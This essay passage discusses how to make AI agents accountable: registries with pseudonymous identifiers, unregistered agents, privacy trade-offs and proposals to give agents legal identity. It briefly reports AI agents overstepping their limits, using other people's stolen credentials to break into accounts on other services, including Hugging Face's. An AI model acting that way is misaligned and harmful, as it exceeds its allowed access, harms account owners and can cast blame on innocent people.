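A stolen credential can also cast suspicion on the wrong person. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI added that its agents had used other people's exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. An investigator using those services' logs would have traced the activity to the accounts' owners.

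A fair rule could assign the losses at each stage to whoever was able to stop the thief. The owner of a credential would bear some responsibility until they reported the theft, but only if they had been careless with the credential. The provider would be responsible from the report until it revoked the credential, and the ticket site from then until it stopped accepting the credential. This would give each of them a reason to act quickly, but it requires reliable records of when each of them acted.

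### The workshop's proposal

The scheme that Hadfield and colleagues describe came out of a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies discussed how to make agents accountable. It tries to make an agent traceable without telling every shop who sent it:

1. A principal registers the agent with an independent registry, which records the connection between them.
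2. The registry issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID. This lets the registry trace the agent to its principal but doesn't reveal the principal to anyone else.
3. The registry also holds an agent profile. It lists the models the agent uses, the tests it has been through, its provider, its principal, what it may do and who approved that.
4. A relying party decides how much to check, from nothing at all to particular parts of the profile, if the agent permits it.
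5. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow. If the agent causes harm, the escrow holder discloses some or all of the data, but only through due process of law.

"Pairwise" usually means that each relying party sees a different identifier. Hadfield and colleagues don't give a formula, but OpenID Connect has long had identifiers of this kind, and one of its methods works roughly like this:

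identifier = H(site ‖ account ‖ secret)

The registry creates an identifier by hashing the site's name, the registry's own number for the account and a secret value. The ticket site gets the same identifier each time, so it can recognise a returning customer. A clothes shop gets a different one, which protects privacy in the same way as a TPM's separate keys. If the hash didn't include the secret value, a site could hash every likely account number and see which result matched the identifier.

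Enforcing ticket limits depends on whether the registry gives an account to each agent or to each principal. If each agent has its own account, a broker with 200 agents appears as 200 unrelated customers. If each principal has one account, all 200 agents show the ticket site the same identifier, and the site can enforce its four-seat limit without learning the broker's name. This would work only if the registry checked identities carefully, the broker couldn't sign up again at another registry, and the agents signed their requests.

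Disclosure would be the hardest part to get right. Hadfield and colleagues would let relying parties ask the registry to trace a PPID "as necessary", but they also want sensitive data released only through legal process. Suppose the site is left with 18 unwanted seats at $180 each, a loss of $3,240. A lawyer could easily charge more than that to obtain a court order. The registry could instead forward the complaint to the fan without revealing the fan's name, and reserve court orders for cases where the fan doesn't respond.

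The proposal needs no new law or public agency, since companies could start with existing standards. That makes it easier to try than the registration bills in Congress, but participation would be voluntary.

### Agents outside the scheme

Operators of the most dangerous agents are the least likely to register them. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* considers an agent built on a freely downloadable model and hosted anonymously. If it damaged an important system, the victim might be unable to find the operator and would be tempted to blame the company that released the model. That company may never have heard of the operator and could not switch the agent off.

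Harvard Gazette (2026) reports on a scheme that sorts agents much as people sort animals, by how dangerous they are and whether somebody is responsible for them. A person bitten by a pit bull can sue its owner, but a person bitten by a fox has no owner to sue.

Registration can still limit what such an agent does, because the agent needs services from others. Hadfield and colleagues suggest requiring more identification for opening a bank account, renting AI chips or making biological materials. Checks by chip rental companies seem particularly valuable because an agent can't run without a computer, but they would miss agents running on their operators' own machines or on stolen computing power. Strict controls on payments might also push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where transactions are hard to reverse and often aren't tied to an identity.

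A dishonest registry is harder to notice than a missing one. It could issue valid PPIDs for principals who don't exist, and the ticket site would find out only when it asked for a name. Auditors could test for this by checking that a random sample of entries belongs to real people. Relying parties could also stop accepting a bad registry's identifiers. Browsers stopped accepting certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011 after an intruder used its systems to issue false ones. DigiNotar went bankrupt, and its honest customers, including the Dutch government, had to replace their certificates quickly. It would be even harder to drop a registry that served millions of agents.

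Courts may also be unable to enforce orders against an honest registry abroad. If the ticket site is in Ohio and the registry and principal are in two other countries, an American court order may have no force in either country. Requests between governments can take months and often cover only criminal cases. A registry could require each foreign principal to appoint a local representative who accepts legal claims, much as the EU does for foreign providers of high-risk AI systems. The representative would also need money or insurance, because otherwise a claimant could win in court and collect nothing.

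### What tracing costs everyone else

A similar dispute over drones has already gone to court. In *Brennan v. Dickson*, Tyler Brennan and the drone retailer RaceDayQuads argued that the Remote ID rule violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches because it amounted to constant tracking without a warrant. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in July 2022. It reasoned that people mostly fly drones in the open, where they can't reasonably expect the drone's location or their own to be private during the flight. The court was judging the rule as written, so it left room for a later challenge if officials used the data to build a picture of someone's life.

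That reasoning gives less support to compulsory IDs for shopping agents. A drone flight is short, public and usually unconnected with the rest of the pilot's life, whereas a personal agent might book a clinic appointment, search for a divorce lawyer and message a friend in the same day. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a phone's past location records, partly because such records reveal so much about a person, and a log of everything someone's agent did could reveal more.

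Aircraft owners have complained about tracking for years, although their flights are as public as a drone's. Elon Musk offered a student $5,000 to stop posting his jet's movements, and Taylor Swift's lawyers threatened the same student with legal action. Owners of small aircraft object that airports use ADS-B data to bill them for landings, although the system was meant for safety. The billing complaint is the more worrying precedent for agent IDs, because it shows how data collected for one purpose comes to be used for others.

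The FAA has responded by letting owners ask it to keep their names and addresses out of the public registry. Some can also fly within the United States under a temporary aircraft address that the public can't look up. The FAA still knows whose aircraft it is, so this works rather like a PPID. But aviation enthusiasts have recognised some of these jets from their usual routes. Likewise, a ticket site may not need the registry to identify a fan if the order includes a delivery address.

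The strongest objection is that governments could misuse the information. A body that certified personal agents as safe might demand to see their instructions, memory and tasks, and would then hold details of people's illnesses, travel and relationships in one place. Democracies could limit access through courts and independent oversight. In an authoritarian state, the security service might get access just by asking, and could use a registry built to trace fraud to trace dissidents.

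One option is to require IDs only for companies' and governments' agents, and exempt personal agents until a court orders disclosure. This would protect most people, but a ticket broker could claim its agents were personal. Another option is to divide the information among several organisations, as pseudonymous certificates for cars do, so that no single organisation can track anyone. That protects people against a curious employee or a hacker who breaks into one database, but a government with power over all the organisations can order them to combine their records.

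Collecting less data protects people better. A registry can record who is responsible for an agent without keeping a history of what it does. It can also give the agent a signed credential that sites check without contacting the registry, which then has no record of where each fan shops. Sites could let agents read pages and compare products without any ID. Fewer checks would also help people who don't use agents. Hadfield and colleagues warn that identity checks also burden humans who have to prove they aren't software.

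### Could the agent itself be responsible?

Some proposals would make an agent, or a company that it runs, answerable in its own name. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount, when it suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this a remarkable submission and in 2024 ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Existing law let the passenger claim from a solvent company, and treating the chatbot as a separate person would only have removed that option.

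Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill to create a "non-human corporation" run by agents or robots. It could sign contracts and hold assets, and it would not need human shareholders. But The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out that a human would still have to answer for the company's debts. That requirement may be the most useful part of the bill for a victim, provided the responsible human has enough money to pay.

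The plan in Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, does more to protect owners. A June draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, and a supervised programme for testing it. The principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that an AIC could do anything a company can, and that the measure is meant to shield owners from liability for what the AI does. The draft isn't law, and Jenkins (2026) didn't expect legislators to introduce it until 2027.

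Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of Norm Ai argue in Fortune (2026) that an AIC would give victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, the secretary of state would run the scheme and Norm Ai is building it, so both have an interest in its success.

An AIC gives victims a defined target for a claim when they would otherwise have none. But an AIC with $10,000 in assets that caused $1 million of damage could pay at most 1% of it. Ordinary companies have limited liability too, and the law accepts this partly because identifiable people run them and can sometimes be sued for their own wrongdoing. If an agent makes every decision, there may be no such person. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers would have a reason to refuse cover for agents they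 considered reckless.

The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* explains that an agent's contract would bind the AIC only if its compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. The owner's protection from liability would also be conditional. If an AIC's agent ordered twenty seats and the compliance record, which the ticket site does not control, was missing, the site might have no contract to enforce. Under ordinary agency law, a company can be bound if it led others to believe that its representative had authority. Sellers would want at least that protection before dealing with an AIC.

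Neither plan would have improved Hugging Face's position, because OpenAI had already come forward and had far more money than any shell company set up for its agents. An anonymous operator who wanted to avoid responsibility would not register a company. A narrower reform would give agents legal duties, such as a duty not to break into computers, without letting them own property or shield anyone from liability. A court could then treat the break-in as a wrongful act and hold the provider liable, as it would hold an employer liable for an employee's acts.
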